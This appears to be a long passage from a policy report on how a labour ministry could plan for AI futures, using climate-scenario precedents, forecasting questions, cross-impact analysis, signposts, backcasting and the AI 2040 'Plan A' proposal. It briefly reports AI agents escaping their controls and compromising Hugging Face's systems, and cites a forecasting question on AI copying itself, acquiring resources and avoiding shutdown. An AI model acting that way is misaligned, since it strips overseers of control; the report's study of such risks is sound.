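Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They labelled the updated version of RCP8.5 "highly unlikely" and the average future without climate policy "unlikely" in a chart that the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) reproduced. They also wanted the IPCC to put probabilities on all its scenarios.

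Critics replied in two ways. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely pathways but argued that a single set of best estimates would create a false sense of certainty. Flood defences can last more than 50 years, so their builders also need to consider unlikely rises in sea level. Schwalm and colleagues (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway itself. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had closely matched it, and they expected current policies to keep emissions near it until mid-century.

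In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judge that emissions as high as RCP8.5's have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. They assign no probabilities, because that would require subjective judgements that climate researchers do not widely share. But they still make rough judgements of likelihood. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider their highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the middle ones.

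The old misreading still caused trouble when RCP8.5 was retired. Hausfather, Peters and Forster describe in *On the death of RCP8.5* how President Trump declared that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The misreading also exaggerates progress. The new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5 but only about 0.7°C less than the average scenario without climate policy.

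### What carries over to AI

Readers could easily misread AI scenarios in the same way. All five UK scenarios leave out new British policy, so a minister who wanted to justify a new law could present Take-Off as what will happen without it. Saying that the scenarios are not predictions might not prevent this, since RCP8.5's creators had published a similar warning.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about human choices applies even more strongly to AI, because a published probability could change the decisions of the companies and governments that read it.

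Other parts of the climate precedent do not carry over to AI. Climate scientists can separate uncertainty about human choices from uncertainty about physics, so once they assume a path for emissions, they can estimate how likely each level of warming is. For the new medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues give a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.7°C. AI researchers have no equivalent method. Scaling laws do not predict when a model will be able to do an accountant's job. AI researchers also disagree about what counts as AGI, a problem climate scientists do not have with a tonne of carbon dioxide.

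Extreme climate pathways are scientifically useful even when they are unlikely, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model. Extreme AI scenarios don't have this use, but they are worth including because they would matter a great deal to people's plans if they happened. Their writers can explain this without implying that the scenarios are likely.

AI scenarios for 2030 will also be tested much sooner than RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario that runs to 2100. RCP8.5 was in use for 15 years, and emissions stayed close to it for much of that time, but that was weak evidence about its later decades. Similarly, if AI keeps pace with a fast scenario for a few years, that is weak evidence about whether the scenario's ending will happen.

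### Plausibility or probability?

Planners outside climate science have the same dispute. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin trace it to different beliefs about what people can know about the future. Probabilities are most useful when the past is a good guide, and plausibility has more appeal when it may not be. But Ramírez and Selin warn that people tend to find a future plausible when it fits what they already believe, so a test of plausibility can remove the scenarios that would have taught them most. They suggest asking whether a scenario makes its readers usefully uncomfortable. If one official finds AGI by 2029 absurd and another finds a ten-year stall absurd, each should probably have to plan for the scenario they reject.

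Stephen Millett, who worked on scenarios at the research organisation Battelle, argued for using probabilities in a 2009 paper. Managers want to know which future is most likely, and he thought expert estimates could help them as long as everyone treated the numbers as judgements. Battelle used cross-impact analysis, in which experts give each possible value of each factor an initial probability, then judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. A computer adjusts the probabilities and identifies combinations that fit together.

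Probabilities can expose contradictions that are easy to miss when every estimate is written as "quite possible". Suppose ministry officials give rapid adoption of AI a 40% chance overall, but 60% if liability rules are loose and 50% if they are strict. If the rules must be one or the other, the overall chance has to lie between 50% and 60%, so the three estimates cannot all be right.

Lempert and colleagues, who include Nakicenovic, propose adding probabilities later. Analysts first compare policies across many scenarios, then work out how likely a bad future would have to be to change the choice. Suppose a long college lease would save the ministry £3 million if students kept coming and waste £7 million if AGI emptied the classrooms. Signing it is worthwhile on average only if the chance of empty classrooms is below 30%. If the two experts' figures of 15% and 56% referred to that outcome,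 the first would favour signing and the second would not. If the lease would instead save £7 million or waste £3 million, the threshold would be 70%, and the ministry could sign without deciding which expert was right.

This use of probability requires less of experts, who only have to say whether their estimate is above or below a threshold. Lempert and colleagues accept that it still requires judgement about which models, policies and futures to include. Planners can also compare policies without probabilities, using the decision rules covered later.

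### How stories affect judgements of likelihood

In psychological experiments, people often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, although it never can be. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, is a reason to be careful about asking people to estimate the probability of a scenario they have just read.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations in that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the two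 events together. Adding a cause made the outcome seem more than three times as likely, even though the first group's question already included a suspension that followed an invasion.

An official could make the same mistake by judging it more likely that a price war between AI companies will lead to mass layoffs of accountants by 2030 than that such layoffs will happen by then for any reason.

Asking for a count instead of a percentage makes a large difference. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% gave a higher number for the men over 55. A ministry could therefore ask its experts to consider 100 possible futures and estimate in how many accountants lose their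 jobs, and in how many of those a price war is the cause.

Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. On the day before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. A single vivid story about AI could have a similar effect, whether it ends in a takeover or in stalled progress.

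Considering several scenarios together may be more useful. In experiments with business students published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that working through multiple scenarios could widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this could help, but only if the wider ranges contain the right answer more often. Someone can widen a range without knowing any more about the subject.

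These findings support recording probabilities before anyone reads the stories, and asking about outcomes separately from the events that lead to them. They are not a reason to leave probabilities out, because a vivid story can just as easily mislead a reader who never states a number.

### From scenarios to forecasting questions

Peter Scoblic, who writes about strategy and foresight, and Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting tournaments identified the "superforecasters", propose a compromise in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They argue that scenarios are too broad to tell policymakers which outcomes to prepare for, while forecasts are precise but too narrow to show what an event would mean. They would use scenarios to choose the questions and have forecasters estimate the probabilities of the answers, so nobody would have to estimate the probability of a whole scenario.

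Each question must pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking for clarification. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, they suggest asking whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. One answer proves little, so they recommend clusters of varied questions. If the forecasts in a cluster move in the same direction, policymakers have a warning before any of the events happen.

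*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint RAND and Metaculus project by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns the proposal into a procedure. Planners write scenarios, break them down into driving forces, and find observable signals of each force. They turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep those whose answers would be most useful for the decision. Planners then check the scenarios against the forecasts and revise them when an answer contradicts their assumptions.

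The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, had already tried something similar with Metaculus. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), IST staff imagined worst cases involving the United States and China and worked out which trends would have to combine to produce them. One resulting question was whether either country would integrate an artificial neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, judged by public information available in 2038. The extra ten years allow for secrecy, but forecasters may have to wait until 2038 to be scored.

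The labour ministry could apply the method to the UK's Transformation Economy and its own slow-adoption scenario, in which AI is as capable but most accountants keep their jobs. An early signal that would help to tell them apart is the number of accountants in work, which officials could turn into a question:

*Will the national labour force survey show at least 5% fewer employed accountants in the last quarter of 2028 than in the last quarter of 2026?*

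Suppose officials put the chance of a "yes" at 40% in Transformation Economy and 8% in the slow-adoption scenario, and a group of forecasters they consult puts the overall chance at 16%. If these were the only two possible futures, and w were the chance of Transformation Economy, then 0.40w + 0.08(1 − w) = 0.16, which makes w 25%. If the forecast rose to 24% during 2027, w would rise to 50%, more than a year before the survey settled the question.

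Officials who disagree at the start can use the same question, and the answer should change their estimates even if they still disagree afterwards. A "yes" is five times as likely in the first scenario as in the second, so it should multiply anyone's odds on the first by five. A sceptic who began at 10% should move to about 36%, and someone who began at 50% should move to about 83%.

All these numbers are invented, and the real calculation would be more complicated. There are more than two possible futures. A recession could also put accountants out of work, so the cluster would need a question about jobs that AI barely affects, and perhaps another about whether insurers will cover accounts that no human has checked. The 40% and 8% are also judgements, so some of the disagreement about AI would become disagreement about those figures.

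Distance in time is a harder limit. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, although Tetlock's early research on expert judgement did not test that limit directly. The accountancy question closes in about two years but the programme runs for ten, so the ministry would need to keep writing new questions and have people to answer them. RAND has closed its crowd-forecasting programme, in which 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts.

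## How do analysts study what must happen before transformative AI arrives?

The number of employed accountants is a late signal because it changes only after firms have adopted AI. Officials can look for earlier evidence by asking what would have to be true before AGI arrives. For example, two advisers whose forecasts for AGI are twenty years apart may agree that developers will get the chips they need and disagree only about whether AI will become reliable. That question is much narrower than whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and evidence on it could appear within a year or two.

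A precondition is something that must be true or happen before a given future can come about. Analysts of AI mostly examine eight candidates: computing power, energy, data, money, the automation of AI research, reliability, adoption and political permission. To test whether one of them is necessary, they can describe the future without it and see whether the description still makes sense. For example, adoption by accountancy firms is necessary for AGI to replace most accountants, but not for AGI to exist.

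| Condition | For AGI to exist | For AGI to replace most accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Necessary, but nobody knows how much | Necessary, to run many copies |
| Energy | Necessary | Necessary, on a larger scale |
| Data | Necessary, though developers can generate some | Helpful, especially firms' own records |
| Money | Necessary while training costs keep rising | Necessary, and AI must be cheaper than the accountant |
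| Automated AI research | Helpful | Helpful |
| Reliability | Necessary under most definitions | Necessary |
| Adoption | Helpful, because customers pay for research | Necessary |
| Political permission | Necessary in at least one country able to build it | Necessary in the ministry's own country |

These entries are disputed judgements. A scaling maximalist would say enough computing power almost guarantees AGI, while LeCun would say no amount of it can make up for a missing idea. A deadline can also turn a helpful condition into a necessary one. Human researchers might eventually reach AGI without automating their own work, but the dates in AI 2027 depend on AI taking over the research.

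### Upstream and downstream drivers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had to sort conditions like these when it cut its long list of parameters to nine. Its reasons for dropping the "upstream" drivers show how much conditions can differ in strength. One such driver is the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful text. CFG would consider the wall breached if developers increased the supply of high-quality text at least fivefold, for instance by having models generate it. It thinks that failing to do so would probably prevent automated AI research, so breaching the wall is close to a necessary condition. A global recession or a chip shortage would only make automated research less likely this decade.

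Someone looking for early evidence should pay more attention to these upstream drivers than CFG did, because they tend to change first.

Some drivers fit neither label. CFG calls a sudden takeoff, from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, an upstream driver because it would make misaligned AI more likely. But such a takeoff could only follow the automation of research, which is one of the nine core parameters. Public backlash is even harder to place, because it is part of a loop that a one-way sorting cannot represent. CFG lists it as upstream since it could stop developers from building larger models, yet mass job losses, which CFG lists as downstream, are one of the most likely causes of a backlash.

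### Physical limits in late 2026

Chips, buildings and electricity are the easiest preconditions to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If both trends continue, the largest training runs will need a growing share of the world's AI chips.

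Developers have some room for this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But the two growth rates differ by a factor of two a year, so even if these three companies took over every AI chip in the world, the three- to fivefold increase would cover the gap for only about two years. They could extend that by training for longer or by moving chips from serving customers to training, but Epoch AI also found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

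Large data centres are visible long before they open. A site that uses a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so most that will open by the end of 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would reach the equivalent of about 6 million H100s by January 2028, so growth will have slowed unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

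Construction schedules also change. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cited Hyperion's main cluster, then expected in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of how long such projects take.

Power may be a tighter limit. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that data centres' electricity demand grew by almost 20% in 2025. Yet the agency has barely changed its central outlook for 2030 from the year before, because of bottlenecks including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which summarises the agency's latest annual outlook, data centres of all kinds now have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, and the agency expects another 120 by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. A renewable power plant takes one to five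 years to complete, but work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

A power shortage would probably do more to limit how many firms can use AI than to stop a leading developer from training a better model. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run 500 to 15,000 times as large as GPT-4's. A 5-gigawatt campus would need only about 4% of the capacity that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030.

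Investment and permission to build are harder to predict. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects a further 75% increase in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that growth in computing power, data and energy could continue to 2030, and named a change in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might not. Some governments and communities have already held up construction. The Week's *Data centers* reports that regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for an Oracle project, and that Google stopped work on two Finnish sites after local protests led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies may build only half of their planned capacity in the near term.

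All these figures concern whether developers can keep scaling up, and provide little evidence about whether scaling will be enough. Hobbs and colleagues point out that scaling laws describe past data and do not guarantee that larger models will be more useful in practice.

### Cross-impact analysis

The preconditions also affect each other. An investor panic would reduce the supply of chips, and automated research might reduce the need for them. Cross-impact analysis, which Millett's colleagues at Battelle used to give scenarios probabilities, is a way to take account of such links. Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* how he and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966, at first as a card game that an aluminium company gave away for its centenary. Gordon and Hayward turned it into a computer program in 1968. The usual steps are:

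1. List the events to study, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Estimate the probability that each will happen by a chosen year.
3. For every ordered pair, ask what the second event's probability would become if the first happened.
4. Check that the answers are compatible with the initial probabilities, and revise those that are not.
5. Have a computer pick an event at random and decide by chance, using its probability, whether it happens. The computer then adjusts the odds of the other events and picks the next one, until it has decided them all.
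6. Repeat this many times. The share of runs in which an event happens is its revised probability.
7. Change one input, such as the probability of a chip shortage, and run the program again to see what else changes.

With only three preconditions, officials can do the arithmetic by hand. The figures below are invented, and refer to the end of 2030.

| Precondition | Probability on its own | Probability if those above it hold |
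|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing at its recent pace | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI does most AI research | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| AI can work for a week unsupervised with few errors | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.448 |

If the preconditions were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. But more compute makes automated research more likely, and both make it more likely that AI will become reliable. If the second and third probabilities rise to 0.7 and 0.8 when the earlier preconditions are met, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448. This is almost twice as high, even though the overall probability of each precondition is unchanged.

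The 0.7 has to pass the check in step 4. Of 100 possible futures, 80 have enough compute and 60 have automated research. Between 40 and 60 must have both, so the chance of automated research given enough compute has to lie between 40/80 and 60/80, or 0.5 and 0.75. Choosing 0.7 means that 56 of the 80 futures with enough compute have automated research, but only 4 of the 20 without enough compute do.

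Two advisers can agree on the probability of each precondition and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about how the preconditions are related. If the individual probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of all three can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.24 if the preconditions are independent, but an adviser who thinks that spending on ever larger training runs comes at the expense of reliability, for example, might put it lower. An official who asked only about each precondition separately would miss this disagreement.

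Links also mean that a setback to one step can make later steps less likely. Suppose power shortages cut the first probability from 80% to 50%. The chance of automated research falls from 60% to 45% (half of 70% plus half of 20%), and the chance of all three falls from 44.8% to 28%.

If all three preconditions are necessary, the probability of AGI by 2030 is at most 0.448, and it may be lower because they may not be sufficient. This kind of calculation is easy to abuse. Ten preconditions with an 80% chance each, treated as independent, have a joint probability of only 11%. Someone who wants a particular figure can lower the result by listing more preconditions or raise it by leaving some out.

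The method also requires many judgements. Ten events require 90 judgements about pairs, and 40 require 1,560, so many that Gordon warns people may fall asleep before they finish. The important interactions may involve three or more events, as with the 0.8 in the last row of the example, but judging the effect of every two events on a third would add another 360 judgements for ten events. No one has shown that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones.

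Analysts can also easily confuse causes with evidence. In Gordon's sample study of the chemical industry, conventional research has a 20% chance of declining returns, and the industry has a 25% chance of moving to research by computer. Declining returns would raise the chance of the move to 50%, while the move would cut the chance of declining returns to 5%. Both claims make sense if they describe how one event would affect the other. As conditional probabilities they contradict each other, because the first implies a 10% chance that both events happen (20% × 50%) and the second implies a 1.25% chance (25% × 5%). The check in step 4 does not detect this contradiction.

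AI has similar loops, since rapid progress could cause a public backlash, which could then stop that progress. Officials therefore need to tell their experts whether they are asking what would follow if an event happened first, or what the experts would conclude if they learned that it had happened.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree needs fewer judgements because it follows only the events that would most change one final estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that probability. The 10% threshold could apply to an event's chance given an earlier event, so the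 answers formed branches.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of a "yes" to each question, and how likely they would consider extinction after a "yes" and after a "no". These estimates give a question's "value of information", or how much the answer should change a person's belief on average. A question about a very unlikely event scores poorly, even if the event would transform someone's view.

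The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten, and those that closed by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Still, all the scores were low. The best question, which does not close until 2050, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It was 6.3% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. With only eight forecasters, the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that the most discussed milestones may not be the ones that would change people's minds.

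The institute also ran an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

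| Group | Median time spent | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 31 hours | 25% | 20% |

The worried experts changed their estimates only slightly, and the debate was not the main reason. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

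One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

A single answer can change an estimate much more than that average suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a question worth 5–10% as much as knowing the outcome for certain, put to a worried expert who starts at 25%. A "yes" would remove most of the worry by lowering the estimate to 6.2%, but it has only a 20% chance. The more likely "no" would raise the estimate only slightly, to 29.7%.

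The project studied catastrophe rather than arrival dates, but it shows how much a dispute can depend on later steps. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts. They disagreed about when AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried experts' median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

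The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried experts cared most about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many advances in capability would have changed neither group's views much. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but people may also be following their group.

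This gives the ministry a reason to ask each adviser in advance what evidence would change their estimate, and to track at least some of what each one names. If officials tracked only what the short-timeline advisers found convincing, they could spend years collecting evidence that the other advisers would dismiss.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that one future is becoming more likely than another. Sarma and colleagues propose five groups of indicators in their RAND report. Four concern the cruxes of the timelines dispute, and the fifth concerns national security. The last column of the table adds evidence from later in 2026.

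| Indicator | What it bears on | Status in early 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new kinds of problem | Whether scaling is enough | Expert level on some science tests, well below it on more novel tasks | Epoch AI's overall index of capability still rising by 14 points a year |
| Automation of AI research | Speed of takeoff | Large gains in programming, but people direct the research | METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier |
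| Economic usefulness | Speed of diffusion | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in national statistics | Demand for AI output growing faster than supply |
| Investment in compute | Whether scaling is enough | Leading training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Training costs growing 3.5-fold a year |
| Sensitive capabilities | National security | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | AI agents escaped their controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems |

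The change most relevant to timelines is in the research row. The reasoning row goes out of date quickly because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of their release. Developments in the compute row may soon make RAND's proposed test of scaling possible. If a training run cost $1 billion in early 2026 and costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the first $10 billion run would come around the end of 2027.

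The economic row matters most to the ministry, and it has the weakest evidence, since demand for AI reveals little about jobs.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations, mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years and spread to consumers very quickly, and none of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy. They suggest this is because meaningful thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about a threshold's significance when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They value indicators mainly as a shared vocabulary that people with different views can use in regular assessments.

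The same history could support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps policy did not change because no government had committed to doing anything when AI reached those milestones. RAND's recommendations partly fit this view, since they call for explicit triggers that would make officials reassess their assumptions without committing them to a particular response. The report's two examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

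METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI has met the second condition. METR attributed about 80% of the company's recent speedup to AI, but that is not the share of research that AI does, because automating a few important tasks could speed up research more than automating many minor ones. Officials who adopted this trigger would need to decide beforehand how to measure AI's share of the research and who outside the company could check the measurement.

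## How can planners work back from a future they want?

In backcasting, planners start with a future that somebody wants, whether or not it seems likely. They work back from it to the present, then check whether the steps are possible in the time available. Analysts who study preconditions start instead with an event that may never occur, such as AGI, and ask what would have to happen first.

### Robinson's six steps

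According to CIO Wiki's *Backcasting*, the Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term in 1982 for a way of developing normative scenarios and exploring whether they are feasible. He was writing about energy policy. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for studying changes 20 to 100 years ahead, mainly in the environment and economic development. The labour ministry might apply his steps as follows.

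| Step | What the ministry would do |
|---|---|
| Decide the purpose of the study | Plan retraining up to the end of 2036 |
| Set goals, constraints and targets | Nobody who loses a job to AI in 2036 waits more than six months for a paid place, within a fixed budget |
| Describe the present system | Count today's colleges, teachers and places |
| List the outside factors | Note what the ministry cannot control, including when AGI arrives |
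| Build the scenario | Describe 2036, then trace the steps back to the present |
| Study the impacts | Check costs, feasibility and side effects, and revise the goal or the path if necessary |

Suppose 200,000 people lose their jobs to AI during 2036, spread evenly over the year, and a course lasts six months. With 60,000 places, the colleges could train 120,000 people a year, so the queue would grow by 80,000 a year. After nine months it would hold 60,000 people, and anyone who joined later would wait more than six months. To meet the target through the end of the year, the ministry would need about 67,000 places and, with 20 students to a teacher, about 3,350 teachers.

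If teachers need two years of training, they must all start by January 2034. Parliament therefore has to approve the money in 2033, and work on larger teacher-training colleges has to begin around 2030. Next year's step is to start counting how many people lose their jobs to AI, because otherwise nobody could tell in 2036 whether the ministry had met its target.

The path may prove impossible. If the country could find only 2,000 teachers, officials would have to cut the course to under four months or accept a longer wait. The path could also have side effects, since many of the new teachers might come from schools already short of staff.

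### Why start with a goal?

Robinson complained that forecasts tend to reproduce present trends and hide the choices behind them. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* illustrates this with road traffic. An agency predicts from past growth that traffic will rise by 50% in ten years, so it builds more roads, which help to make the prediction come true. If the agency had instead set out to cut traffic by 20%, it would have chosen different policies. The first future has almost twice as much traffic as the second, yet the forecast presents it as a fact to prepare for.

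The French *prospective* tradition takes a similar view. Gaston Berger said that there is a future to be made, rejecting the idea that the future is a hidden fact experts could uncover. Bertrand de Jouvenel argued that people cannot know the future with certainty but can influence it by acting. On this view, planning is a kind of design, and planners have to work within the limits of their circumstances.

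People can also use too little imagination when they design a future. DPMC, the department that serves New Zealand's prime minister and cabinet, advises planners to explore a range of possible futures before they choose one, because otherwise the future they want may be a simple projection of today. The ministry's target has this weakness because it is based on the assumption that people who lose a job to AI will find another after retraining.

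### AI 2040 as a normative scenario

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published a plan for avoiding the bad outcomes in that story. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads control of it among many companies and countries. They call the story primarily a recommendation. They want governments to adopt the plan, and they predict the effects the story describes if governments do. It is a normative scenario but not a strict backcast, because it runs forwards from the present.

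| Year | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the main issue in the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, and new training stops for about six months while they set up inspections |
| 2030 | AI would have fully automated AI research by now without the deal |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% in a year |
| Mid- to late 2030s | AI surpasses top human experts, and development pauses again |
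| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest |
| 2040 | Developers build superintelligence |

Kokotajlo explains his plan's main design choices in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, governments gain time by banning the rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Companies publish their research, including how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods or hidden biases. Without a runaway leader or secret methods, other companies and countries can catch up.

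The last choice is to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with far more computing power than they had at the start. The US therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each can destroy the other's without killing anyone. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

The plan depends on several disputed assumptions. The team expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and does not expect the leading company to slow down by itself. Kokotajlo thinks researchers can probably align superintelligence, but doubts that even a decade would be enough without help from AI. The plan also assumes that inspectors can find nearly all the relevant chips. The team estimates that about 99% of them are in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring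 would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

The team compares its proposal with four others.

| Plan | What the US does | Why the team rejects it or worries about it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down, with each side checking the other | Regulators could approve a dangerous AI, or the deal could collapse |
| B | Slows down a little and sabotages Chinese AI to keep its lead | It could lead to open conflict |
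| C | Spends its lead over China on safety | A few months is too little time |
| D | Lets companies race | People could lose control of AI, or a few people could control everyone else |
| S | Shuts down advanced AI development | The agreement would be hard to reach and might not last |

The team does not expect governments to choose Plan A, the plan it favours. It gives Plan D a 25–50% chance, according to TIMEWELL (2026). Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance. (The 5–20% in the 80,000 Hours interview includes similar plans.) They also estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying 3–15% by the remaining 52% gives roughly a 2–8% chance that a deal is made and lasts. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

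### The date as a policy choice

AI 2040 drops the AI Futures Project's usual assumption that no government slows progress, so governments can influence when superintelligence arrives. In the story it arrives in 2040, and the project says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In Robinson's terms, the labour ministry has to treat the arrival date as an outside factor, while the American and Chinese governments could make it a target.

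Under the plan, governments choose a condition for going ahead. The year 2040 is the team's guess at when the world would meet it, not a deadline. If researchers still could not align superintelligence by then, the pause could continue. Richard Ngo, who advised on the scenario, wanted to remove the dates because he feared readers would fixate on 2040. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have complained if they were missing.

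The headline date also matters less to the ministry than it seems. The story delays superintelligence far more than it delays job losses, although Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a call to "slow everything down". In the story, AI can already do most people's work by the time the ministry's programme closes at the end of 2036. Officials who heard that governments had put off superintelligence until 2040 might wrongly conclude that the accountancy course was safe.

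Delay also has a drawback, because any runaway AI progress that follows would be faster. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the world's computing power keeps growing during the pause, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and about another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so progress would be 5² = 25 times as fast in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast by 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

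The added danger of a failed deal matters little if, without the deal, an unrestricted race would almost certainly have killed everyone. It matters more if a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual anyway, because Plan A would then create a new danger. Kokotajlo replies that a collapse should leave the world no worse off than if it had never made the deal. His reasons are that countries would know more about alignment by then and would destroy the extra data centres, so his answer depends on countries actually destroying them.

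### Scenario scrutiny

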